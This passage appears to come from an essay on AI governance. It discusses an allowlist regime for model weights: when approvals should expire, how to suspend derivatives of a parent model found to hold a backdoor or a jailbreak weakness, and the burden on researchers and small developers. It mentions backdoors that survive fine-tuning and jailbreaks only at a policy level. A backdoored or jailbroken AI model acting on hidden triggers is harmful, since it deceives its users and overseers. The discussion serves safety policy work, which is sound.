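An approval based on this year's tests may look unwise once people discover better jailbreaks. Expiry dates would force a new test, but with 100,000 new approvals a year and annual renewal, the authority would have to retest 500,000 files a year after five years. It could let a model's approval lapse if nobody asks to renew it, but researchers would lose access to old models they need to repeat earlier experiments.

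Revoking approval is hardest when the problem is in a parent model. If investigators find a backdoor in the parent, the authority should probably suspend every derivative, since some backdoors survive fine-tuning. Signed records would let it identify the declared derivatives at once. If the parent is only vulnerable to a new jailbreak, retesting the derivatives before suspending them would be fairer, since some may not share the weakness. Otherwise, the hospital could lose its discharge-summary model overnight because of a fault the model doesn't have. For less urgent problems, the authority could give users notice and time to switch.

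### The cost to researchers and small developers

Researchers have the strongest objection to all four rules, because safety research often requires making models harmful on purpose, and without that research nobody would know how easily safeguards fail. Hossain and colleagues' tests alone involved 7,560 attack runs. No authority could review each resulting model beforehand, and a sensible one would refuse to approve most of them.

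Ordinary developers have a similar problem. They usually try many versions of a model before choosing one, and they have to run each version to see whether it works. If a chip runs only approved weights, they can't produce anything worth submitting. They would need a development mode that runs unapproved models on a few chips for a limited time. But even a short session could be enough for someone seeking instructions for a weapon.

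Delay and expense would hurt small organisations most. A large company can employ people to handle applications, while a student or a volunteer project may give up. A 90-day review would nearly double the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power. They suggest limiting it to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. An allowlist that covers small fine-tunes can't be limited to large-scale computing, so it needs other protections, such as deadlines for decisions, published reasons for refusals and an independent appeal.

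For derivatives of the most dangerous parent models, the development mode should probably be available only in supervised data centres, with free or cheap access for researchers without the backing of a large institution. This would still be a loss for people used to experimenting on their own machines. For weaker parent models, the authority should leave development unrestricted, because restrictions would prevent little harm and obstruct many people.
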